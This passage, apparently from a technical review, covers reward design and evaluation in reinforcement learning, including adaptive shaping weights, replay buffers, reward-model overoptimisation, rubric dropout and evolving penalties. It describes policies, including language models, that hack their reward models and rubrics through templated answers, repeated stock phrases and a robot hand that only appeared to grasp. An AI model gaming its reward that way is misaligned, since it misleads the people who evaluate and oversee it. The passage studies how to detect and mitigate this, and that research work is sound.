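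On a simulated driving task, Qian and colleagues found that removing the slowly updated copy lowered performance and made the results more variable. They also set the learning rates so that the reward network changed at least as fast as the critic, and the critic at least as fast as the policy, so that the critic could adjust before the policy changed much. But with a slowly updated copy, the policy learns partly from an outdated reward. According to Bahrpeyma, how the speed of reward changes relates to the stability of learning is unresolved.

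The full method beat PPO agents that used the rewards written by the winner and runner-up of a 2020 driving competition. Some of that lead may come from policy selection. At the end of each round, the program trains several versions of the policy and keeps the one that scores best on the task metric, a step ordinary PPO lacks. Qian and colleagues re-evaluated their chosen hyperparameters on 20 new seeds, so lucky tuning seeds can't explain the lead. However, they focused on a single driving scenario, so it is unclear how well the learned reward would work on other roads.

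### Returns under different weights are not comparable

A training curve usually shows the return under the current reward, so if the weights change, the curve can rise or fall without any change in behaviour. When the robot's progress weight falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the return from a perfect trip falls from 3 to 1, and raising the weight again would look like an improvement.

This can lead a designer to save the wrong policy. Suppose one checkpoint reached the dock in 70% of attempts while w₁ was 0.5, and a later one reached it in 95% while w₁ was 0.3. If the robot stood still in the other attempts, the average returns were 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. A program that kept the checkpoint with the highest return would keep the worse policy. Keeping the highest-return checkpoint helped in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, but there each reward stayed fixed during its run.

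The designer should rescore every checkpoint with the same measure, normally the task metric. Plotting each reward term before weighting also helps. A drop in metres gained means the robot's behaviour has changed, whereas a drop in w₁ × progress alone may be due to the weight.

### Every weight update uses the outer score

A search over 60 fixed rewards uses 60 validation scores. An outer loop that changes the weights after every ten policy updates uses 1,000 scores in a run of 10,000 updates, and more in a longer run. Each new set of weights also depends on the earlier scores, and validation error can grow fastest with this kind of dependence.

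A gradient can give more information than a score because it shows how to change every weight at once. In the earlier example of 60 useless shaping terms, a designer tested each one on the same 25 maps and then combined them, for a false gain of about 62 points. An exact outer gradient for those maps would give the apparent effect of all 60 terms in one update. If the effects are additive, a step along this gradient with the same overall size as the designer's combination would appear to add about 10 × √60 ≈ 77 points on those maps, but would add nothing on average on new ones.

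New episodes reduce this problem only if they use new maps. The risk is greater when the weights can vary by state, because the outer loop can then learn to reward the agent for visiting particular places on the validation maps.

Some adaptive methods change the weights without using a validation score. A fixed schedule doesn't need one during the run, and Choi and colleagues say they adjusted the weights in response to training curves. The designer can still overfit by trying several schedules or adjustment rules and keeping the one that does best in validation.

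### Stored experience carries old rewards

Algorithms such as DDQN keep past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it many times. If each stored step includes its total reward, the buffer will contain rewards calculated with different weights. Suppose the robot moved one metre towards the dock and used four units of energy. With w₂ at 0.3, this step earns 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 while w₁ is 0.5, and 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9 after w₁ changes to 0.3. The algorithm may then train on both rewards for the same action in the same state.

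If the reward is a weighted sum, the program can store the value of each term separately and calculate the total with the current weights whenever it reuses a step. All the rewards in a batch then use the same weights, although the critic still has to adapt each time the weights change.

### Potentials that change over time

Potential-based bonuses need more care, because each one depends on two states. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko proved that such a bonus can still preserve the best policy when the potential changes, provided it has the form

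bonus = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

Here Φₖ is the potential when the agent leaves state s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the potential when it arrives in s′. When the agent later leaves s′, the program must subtract the same value of Φₖ₊₁(s′) that it added on arrival. The intermediate terms then cancel as they do with a fixed potential, and the remaining terms do not depend on the agent's choices.

As Bahrpeyma restates the theorem, the discount factor must be below 1, and shaping must not affect the task reward or how the environment responds to actions. The potentials must be known at the time of each move. If the task never ends, the potentials must stay within fixed bounds. If it does end, the final state's potential must not depend on the last action, and designers usually set it to zero.

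The same rule applies when a designer changes the weight on a bonus, because multiplying a potential by a changing weight produces a changing potential. Suppose γ is 1, Φ(A) is 0 and Φ(B) is 2, and the weight falls from 1 to 0.5 while the agent is moving from A to B. Multiplying each bonus by the weight at departure would give 2 for going to B and −1 for returning, so the agent would gain 1 from the loop. The correct method multiplies each potential by the weight when the agent is in that state. The bonuses are then 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 1 and 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1, which cancel. Changing the weight only between episodes avoids the problem for agents that learn from complete, recent episodes.

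A replay buffer can break the cancellation even if the program calculated every bonus correctly at the time. Suppose an agent goes from A to B and back while Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 2 and γ = 1. The program later revises Φ(B) to 5. When it reuses the two moves, it recalculates the arrival potentials but uses the stored departure potentials.

| Move | Original bonus | Only arrival potentials updated | Both potentials updated |
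|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 − 0 = 2 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| B to A | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Whole loop | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If only the arrival potentials are updated, the agent appears to earn 3 each time it goes round the loop, so it may learn to circle forever, like the bicycle. Discounting doesn't solve this, because the agent still earns 2.97 per loop when γ is 0.99.

Leaving all the old bonuses unchanged can also cause trouble if the buffer mixes old and new experience unevenly. Suppose 60% of the stored moves from A to B happened after the revision, but only 30% of the moves from B to A did. The average bonuses are then 3.8 and −2.9, so going from A to B and back appears to earn a net bonus of 0.9.

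The safest option is to recalculate both potentials whenever the program reuses a move. Bahrpeyma points out that this gives the learner an ordinary fixed-potential reward at each moment, so it can't gain extra reward by repeating a loop. But the reward still changes during training, and the theorem doesn't show that the program will learn well under those changes.

Bahrpeyma also warns against reading too much into published guarantees. Bootstrapped shaping, for example, uses the learner's own current value estimates as the potential. The review puts it in the class with the strongest guarantee, but only because of the mathematical form of its bonus. This classification does not show that the estimates will converge, or that a version with neural networks and a replay buffer meets the theorem's conditions. Bahrpeyma argues that when a potential depends on the learner's internal state, the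 classification alone does not justify claiming that the best policy in the original environment is unchanged. Where later work has found an error in a method's proof, the review lists only the weaker guarantee that still holds.

### Separate data for each decision

A run that adapts its shaping weights involves at least four decisions that can overfit: how to update the policy, how to update the weights, which checkpoint to keep, and whether the result is good enough to report. A clean design uses different data for each decision.

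| Data | Purpose | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Training maps | Policy updates | Return under the current shaped reward |
| Outer-loop maps | Weight updates | Task metric |
| Checkpoint maps | Choosing a saved policy | Task metric |
| Sealed maps | Final report | Task metric |

The checkpoint maps should differ from the outer-loop maps. The weights will have adapted to the outer-loop maps, so a checkpoint may score best on them only because the weights suited those maps at that point in training. The final evaluation should use the task metric without shaping terms and remove any other help that the agent received only during training.

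The outer loop has its own settings, such as how often the weights change and how far they can move. The designer should choose these using complete practice runs before starting the final runs. To show that the adaptive method works reliably, the designer then needs to repeat the whole process, including the weight updates, with new seeds.

### Controls for adaptive weights

A good final score doesn't show that the weights needed to change, because the outer loop may have found weights that would have worked from the start. Three controls, all run with new training seeds, help to distinguish these two explanations.

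| Control | Weights used during training | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen initial weights | The starting weights throughout | Whether changing the weights helped |
| Frozen final weights | The adaptive run's last weights throughout | Whether a fixed reward would do as well |
| Replayed schedule | The adaptive run's weights, changed at the same steps | Whether the weights must respond to the learner |

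Suppose the adaptive runs reach the dock in 80% of attempts on the sealed maps. If runs with the frozen final weights also reach 80%, the designer can publish those weights and drop the outer loop. If the frozen weights reach 65% but the replayed schedule reaches 80%, the order of the changes matters, but the weights don't have to react to each new learner. If the replayed schedule also reaches only 65%, the weights may need to respond to each run. Or the recorded schedule may have been poor, so it is best to replay schedules from several adaptive runs rather than one picked by its score.

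The comparison should also give the controls the same total computation. If the outer loop uses 20% of all the training and evaluation steps, the controls should use that many steps to train longer or to select from more candidate policies.

### SEAL as an example

*SEAL* follows several of these principles. It trains language-model agents to complete tasks with software tools, such as finding the cost of a flight, and an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The tasks, tools, checker and reward stay fixed during training, but the hints shown to the agent change, and so does a weight that controls how much each attempt counts in the policy update. This weight multiplies the update rather than a reward term, so it is not strictly a shaping weight, but it raises the same questions about evaluation.

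The weights depend on what went wrong. A set of fixed rules labels each turn, for example as an unnecessary tool call or a wrong final state. Each label has a value between 0.5 and 2, and an attempt's weight is the average over its turns. A label's value rises when the error is common and the attempts containing it usually fail. For an error with a starting value of 1 that accounts for 40% of the labels, in attempts that succeed 10% of the time, the target value is

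1 × (1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 1.36,

as long as the error has occurred at least 32 times. The program moves only a quarter of the way towards the target in each round, so the value rises to 1.09. Like the slowly updated copy of a reward network, this prevents sudden jumps.

These updates rely only on failures on training tasks, so they use no validation data. The 400 evaluation examples share no scenarios with the training examples. The researchers removed the hints during evaluation, so the scores reflect what the agent had learned. The table shows the results for one model, which scored 14% before training. In the "static" conditions the hints did not adapt, and in the "equal" conditions every attempt had the same weight.

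| Hints | Weights on attempts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Equal | 30.75% |
| Static | Equal | 34.75% |
| Adaptive | Equal | 34.50% |
| Static | Adaptive | 35.50% |
| Adaptive | Adaptive | 40.25% |

The controls show that a good part of the improvement may not come from adaptation. Static hints account for 4 of the 9.5 points between the first row and the last. Adaptive weights add only 0.75 points (three examples out of 400) when the hints are static, but 5.75 points when the hints adapt too. The researchers suggest that the two changes work well together because the weights can help only on tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail, and better hints can create more such tasks.

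That explanation is plausible, but each row comes from a single training run. The evidence for it is that the weights add 5 more points when the hints adapt than when they don't, a difference calculated from four runs. If accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, this difference would have a standard deviation of 5 points, so the result could easily be chance. Four runs per condition would halve the standard deviation of the difference.

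The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights. The adaptive version starts with unequal values, such as 2 for an unnecessary tool call and 1 for a wrong final state, while the control treats every attempt equally. Those starting values might work just as well if they never changed, which a run with frozen weights would test. Many of them are also above 1, so they make some policy updates larger, much as a higher learning rate would. A run that gives every attempt the adaptive run's average weight would test for that effect.

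## Reward models and rubrics that are updated during training

Nobody can write a short program that measures whether a story is good. For tasks like this, designers usually train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. The reward function is then itself trained on limited data. Many designers update it while the policy is training, because policies tend to find responses that it scores too highly.

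### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People see a prompt x with two responses and mark the one they prefer, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. The standard Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of this choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y⁺ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺))).

Training adjusts the reward model r to minimise the average of −ln P over all comparisons. If r gives the preferred response a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If people had preferred the other response, the loss would be 1.31. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change P or the loss, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

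Designers measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs held out of its training in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. But these pairs usually come from the same earlier policy as the training pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better among the responses people compared, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself. That rule also works on the held-out pairs, whose answers are about as long as those in the training pairs. The policy then learns to write much longer answers, where the rule no longer holds.

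A reward model is overfit if it predicts its training comparisons better than new comparisons of the same kind, which a held-out set can reveal. A policy is overoptimised when further training raises the score the reward model gives its responses while their true quality falls. This can happen even when the reward model predicts held-out comparisons well, and detecting it requires judgments of the policy's current responses.

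### When one option has few comparisons

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how both problems can arise from the same data. Suppose there are three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times but the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third option wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the loss is lowest when the reward model gives that result a probability of 1, so training pushes the third option's score towards infinity. The reward model then predicts new comparisons badly, and a policy that maximises its score will choose the third option, whose true reward is 0.

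This requires at least three options, because with only two, all 1,001 comparisons would be between the same pair. It becomes more likely with more options. If ten worthless options were each compared once with the best, at least one would win by luck 96% of the time.

Iterative Data Smoothing updates the labels as well as the reward model. In each pass through the data, it fits the model to the labels, then replaces each hard label of 0 or 1 with a softer one based on the model's prediction. A pair compared 1,000 times influences the model enough to bring its prediction close to the true preference rate, while a pair compared only once has so little influence that its label softens before the model can fit it. Zhu and colleagues report that this improved reward training both in small problems like this example and with neural networks.

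They say the root cause of both problems is that the standard loss handles unevenly covered data poorly, which is probably too strong a claim. In the three-option example, the policy goes wrong only if the single comparison gives a misleading result, but Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation even when the labels contained no random errors.

### The gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues needed more judgments than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one this "gold" model scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and held out the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the resulting policies with the gold model.

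They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the original policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while PPO changes the policy itself. They measured the distance from the original policy by the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's responses, where π₀ is the original policy. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score, R, closely followed these curves:

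best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β ln d)

The first term is the gain the policy would make if the proxy stayed equally reliable, and β sets how quickly that gain disappears. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gain of 1 when n is about 150. When n is about 22,000, the gain is only 0.75, although the proxy score is higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

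Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original policy had about the same effect as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Selection bias alone can't explain why the gold scores fell. If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, part of every gain in proxy score would be real, as with the best of 60 shaping weights. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues think the gold scores fell mostly because the policy moved to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

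These experiments measure the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels, but they can't show whether the labels match what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model that made the same error as those human judges would have scored the hand as a success.

### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and found that the peak gain in gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln M). They also proved a limit on the gain in a simplified model:

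gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best suitable one of these. As with selection bias, the expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of candidates. If σ and p are both 1 and K is large, multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 raises the limit only from 3.8 to 5.2.

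The experiment gives strong evidence of diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and ln M explained 99.0%. The reported gains are also optimistic, because Aouad and colleagues chose n for each proxy by its gold score, which a designer without a gold model couldn't do. They only selected or reweighted responses from one fixed policy, and they leave training the policy and collecting comparisons based on earlier results for future work.

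### Collecting new judgments in rounds

If overoptimisation happens because the policy moves to unfamiliar responses, an obvious remedy is to collect judgments of those responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to predict the effect of doing this repeatedly. If α and β stay the same and the policy covers an equal part of the distance d in each of k rounds, the final gold score would be βd ln k higher than with one round. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, but going from three to four would add only 0.29βd.

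Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining of the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preference judgments instead of people. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts and the gold model labelled them. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new proxy reward model and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Most results come from eight seeds.

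Retraining clearly reduced overoptimisation. When the KL divergence passed about 200, policies from the first round fell to negative gold scores, while those from the fourth round stayed positive. The best method trained each proxy reward model on the data from all rounds so far. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Part of this improvement may come from more data, since the best method used up to 4,000 comparisons by the end. But the gold scores also improved when Wolf and colleagues kept only the latest 1,000, so fresh comparisons seem to help even without a larger dataset. A single round with 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's responses would show how much quantity matters.

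The policy's starting point also mattered, and restarting from the original policy in every round worked best. When each round continued from the previous policy, overoptimised policies often failed to recover, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. A designer who notices overoptimisation should therefore retrain the reward model and also return to an earlier policy checkpoint.

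### Rubrics with randomly missing criteria

Some designers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good response, instead of training a reward model on comparisons. A language model judge decides which criteria each response meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. A policy can exploit a rubric too, for instance by starting every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy a criterion about organisation.

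At each training step, the method in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly drops some of the criteria for each prompt and scores all the responses to that prompt on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore no longer earns a reward every time. These changes to the rubric don't depend on any score, so they give the designer no new way to overfit to validation data.

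Yang and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on separate benchmarks and scored its answers with both the training judge and a stronger "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gold judge cost about 20 times as much, so they used it only for testing. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model, as percentages of the full rubric score.

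| Questions | Criteria dropped | Best gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

On the medical questions with the full rubric, the gold score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge can't explain this, because it would shift a whole curve up or down without changing its direction. They acknowledge that the gold judge's errors could have changed as the policy's style changed. But the policy's answers also became more like templates, which supports their view that the policy was exploiting the rubric.

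Dropping criteria only slowed the decline. On the science questions, the gold score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Stopping full-rubric training at its peak would have helped more, since its best score was 67.5 and the dropout runs averaged at most 57.4 late in training.

### Penalties written during training

Other methods revise the criteria in response to what the policy does. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes two faults that such revisions can address, namely loopholes in a criterion and new kinds of bad behaviour that the rubric doesn't cover. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, uses rubrics that change as the policy finds new evidence and behaviours. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, *DR Tulu* keeps adding negative rules for tricks that appear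 during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead rewrites and reweights criteria after policy errors while preserving the original requirements.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, combine a fixed reward model with a changing list of penalties. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their reward-model scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour.
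2. It can add one new penalty, with a written description of the habit.
3. A smaller language model checks every new response against the current penalties, and the program subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each match.
4. The program removes a penalty when none of the sampled responses trigger it.

A response with a reward-model score of 1.2 and two penalties therefore earns 0.2, less than a plainer response with a score of 0.9.

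Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps each on counselling and story writing, and measured quality with external benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Training reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval (counselling) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| MindEval (counselling) | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| EQ-Bench (writing) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
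| EQ-Bench (writing) | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained "galactic", whatever the prompt. The method can't prevent such habits from appearing, because it can create a penalty only after a habit has occurred in several responses.

The penalties seem to have improved style more than substance. On MindEval, the late average rose by 1.14 points for natural, unrepetitive communication but by only 0.19 for clinical accuracy. Without the communication score, the overall lead falls from 0.45 to 0.29.

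Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000, each contrasting a response that triggered no penalties with one that did. Its accuracy on the test set hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a new policy against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the tricks the policy learned were different from the earlier ones.

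This is good evidence that held-out accuracy doesn't show whether a reward model is safe to optimise. It is weaker evidence against retraining, because the retraining used no new judgments. Baldo and colleagues chose the preferred responses partly for their high scores under the old reward model, so the new pairs could teach the new model some of the old one's mistakes.

### What changes when the evaluator changes

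Like returns under different shaping weights, scores from different rounds are not directly comparable, because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each model's scores so that the original policy averaged zero, and Wolf and colleagues standardised rewards before comparing models. Some learning algorithms are less affected because they compare each response only with other responses to the same prompt, so a constant shift cancels out.

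Evaluators can still rank checkpoints differently after their scores are put on one scale. Suppose a policy's validation answers meet eight of ten equally weighted criteria. The designer then adds two criteria that the policy fails, so its score drops from 80% to 67% although its answers haven't changed. After more training, the answers meet seven of the old criteria and both new ones. The score has risen from 67% to 75% under the new rubric but fallen from 80% to 70% under the old one. Even if the designer scores both checkpoints with the same rubric, which checkpoint scores higher depends on the rubric used.

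Retraining can also preserve an error that appears in every round of judgments. If people always judge the robotic hand from the same camera angle, more comparisons will only strengthen the reward model's mistaken prediction that the hand is grasping the ball. Some methods for choosing which pairs to judge make such errors harder to find. For example, a baseline in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trains several reward models and collects judgments on the pairs where their predictions differ most. This saves effort, but if all the models make the same mistake about a pair, that pair is unlikely to be chosen.

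### How well the safeguards work

One safeguard is a fixed reference set of responses with trusted judgments. It provides a common scale and can show when an update has made the reward model worse at something it used to get right. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are about equally robust to optimisation. But the reference set contains old responses, and in Baldo and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on a fixed test set did not reveal the new tricks.

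Fresh judgments on current responses address this weakness, and Wolf and colleagues' results support retraining on them. The designer should also set some of them aside to check the reward model before retraining it. With 200 new pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 78% to 65%.

However, comparing current responses with each other won't reveal a fault they all share. For example, choosing between two stories about galactic empires doesn't show whether the policy should write about something else. Some pairs should therefore contain a current response and one from an earlier policy.

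Designers can also test each update before adopting it. *HarnessRL* (2026) changes its training setup as the policy learns, and measures the main candidate changes on a frozen copy of the current policy before accepting them. This can catch a harmful change, but the measurements then count as validation data.

The final score should come from an evaluator that never supplied rewards, labelled training data or guided an update. The gold models in Gao and colleagues' and Wolf and colleagues' experiments don't meet this condition, because they also labelled the proxies' training data. That suits experiments on overoptimisation, but a designer who used the same model for labelling and final scoring couldn't detect errors in its labels. Yang and colleagues' gold judge was more independent, since it came from a different company and played no part in training. *MetaRubric* similarly uses a panel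 of three stronger judges on a separate test set. In Baldo and colleagues' study, the benchmarks did not influence the penalties, but some of the same researchers had developed MindEval, so their views of good counselling may have shaped both the method and the test.

A separate judge may share the training judge's mistakes, especially if both are language models. Shared mistakes raise both scores and narrow the gap between them. A widening gap is therefore a useful warning, but a small gap doesn't show that the policy is good, so people still need to check some of the responses.

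The final evaluator, like any sealed test, can't also be used to decide when to stop training. If Yang and colleagues had used their gold judge to stop the science run before most of the decline, they would have needed another judge, or people, to score the final model on new questions.
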